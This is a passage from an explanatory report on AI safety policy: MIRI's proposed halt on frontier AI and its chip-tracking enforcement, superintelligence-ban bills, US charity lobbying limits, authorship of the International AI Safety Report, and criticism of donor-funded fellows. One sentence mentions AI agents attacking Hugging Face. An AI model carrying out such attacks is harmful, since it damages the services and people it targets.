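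The coalition would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Because better algorithms would let people train a more capable model with the same number of operations, the agreement would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. This ban would presumably affect university departments as well as companies. It seems much harder to enforce than the rules on chips, because chips are expensive and come from a few factories, while an idea for a better algorithm is easy to hide.

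Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, people would lose benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. They also admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

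Support for a ban on superintelligent AI has grown. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI, create a federal department for it, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). MIRI may have helped to make such proposals thinkable, but the timing alone cannot prove it, and the bills followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. MIRI does not think an American law would be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

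At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that investors would remove any who did so alone. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives, and said he had come to the summit because governments needed to understand the problem. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, notes that India, the host, was itself regulating AI very lightly.

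### How much charity law restricts them

Like other American charities, MIRI can choose to have the tax authorities judge its lobbying by a sliding scale based on its annual spending. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in all. At MIRI's 2025 level of spending, it could spend a little over $500,000 on lobbying, but only a quarter of that, roughly $130,000, on urging the public to contact legislators.

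These sums are small for a campaign, but the law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence particular legislation. A book calling for a halt to AI development does not usually count, and neither does testimony that a committee has requested in writing, or advice to officials about regulations. A treaty counts as legislation only once American representatives have begun negotiating it, so MIRI can promote its draft agreement freely for now, but campaigning for a specific bill would count as lobbying. Donors who want to fund unlimited lobbying can give to a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, but they cannot deduct those gifts from their taxes.

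GovAI's parent is also an American charity, so the same limits apply to it. They also apply to private universities, while public universities have their own rules. However, a professor who speaks in a personal capacity is not lobbying on the university's behalf.

### Who writes the international report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest the field has to an official summary of the evidence. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The following table counts the 2026 edition's writers and senior advisers once each, by listed affiliation. It excludes Bengio, his two special advisers, the countries' nominees and the secretariat.

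| Listed affiliation | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | 17 |
| Other academic research institute | 4 | 3 |
| Independent institute or think tank | 12 | 2 |
| Government agency | 1 | 0 |
| Other body | 0 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Frontier company | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **24** |

Independent institutes did much more of the writing than their small share of published safety research would suggest. Ten of the twelve writers in that row come from specialist groups such as GovAI, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, and the other two from general policy think tanks. Universities dominate among the senior advisers, but only one of the five people who led the writing or a chapter gave a university as their affiliation. One likely reason is that an institute can assign someone to a government report for months, whereas tenure committees give junior academics little credit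 for such work.

The count cannot show who influenced the text most or who paid the writers. A researcher at Oxford may depend on the same donor as one at GovAI. Counting one affiliation per person also leaves out past jobs and other current posts; Bengio lists three affiliations. No company staff are among the writers, but companies had some influence. Eighteen businesses, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, although the writers had the final say.

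The same lists give some evidence on whether campaigning damages a researcher's standing. MIRI supplied none of the writers or senior advisers, and is not among the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft. But Russell is a senior adviser, and he warns of extinction at least as publicly as most people at MIRI, so campaigning evidently does not disqualify someone with his academic record. MIRI's absence may have more to do with its unusually confident predictions, or with its lack of close ties to universities, which began well before the campaign. The invitation to brief the UN's scientific advisers suggests that its technical work on verification is still well regarded.

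MIRI's researchers study whether a halt is feasible while their colleagues campaign for one, so readers have reason to wonder whether MIRI would publish a finding that a halt could not work. Scher and colleagues listed many drawbacks of the agreement, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still concluded that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now.

### Objections to donor-funded policy staff

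The best-known criticism of the field's influence concerns junior staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's summary of the article (2023), critics feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies sooner. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded new groups had appeared in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism.

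Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he objected that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the laws that govern the industry. Horizon replied that its fellowships did not pursue particular policy goals and that it did not screen applicants' beliefs.

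Stretton's description is not quite accurate, because donors, not companies, paid the fellows, though some of those donors had invested in Anthropic. Horizon's reply is incomplete, because a programme can attract people who mostly agree without asking about their beliefs, especially if its funder has spent years building the community they come from. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the programme partly because every fellow who had finished it by then had stayed in policy or public service. A critic could cite the same fact as evidence that the donors' influence lasts. But without a fellow, a congressional office with no technical staff might turn to company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the result.

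It is difficult to judge whether long-term risks got too much attention, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the fellows. The international report gives the critics some support. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a UN panel. Even in the 2026 edition, loss of control takes up only about eight of the 52 pages on risks, and the rest deal with subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks and jobs.

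By 2026 the criticism was coming from several political directions. In September senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, accusing the movement of promoting AI "doom" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Others called this a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued that groups warning about AI were less independent than they seemed. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth.

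These critics cannot all be right about what the donors want. In 2023 critics said the donors would spare companies from regulation, and by 2026 they said the donors were frightening people about AI. A large company might conceivably want both, if alarm led to rules that only large companies could afford. But that does not explain MIRI's agreement, which would stop everyone, including Anthropic, from training new frontier models.

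The charge about money has more substance, since several of the field's main donors have held shares in Anthropic. It is also useful to political opponents, who can discredit one donor and then dismiss dozens of organisations without answering their arguments. Professors on university salaries are less exposed to the charge, but many of their students and research centres depend on the same donors.
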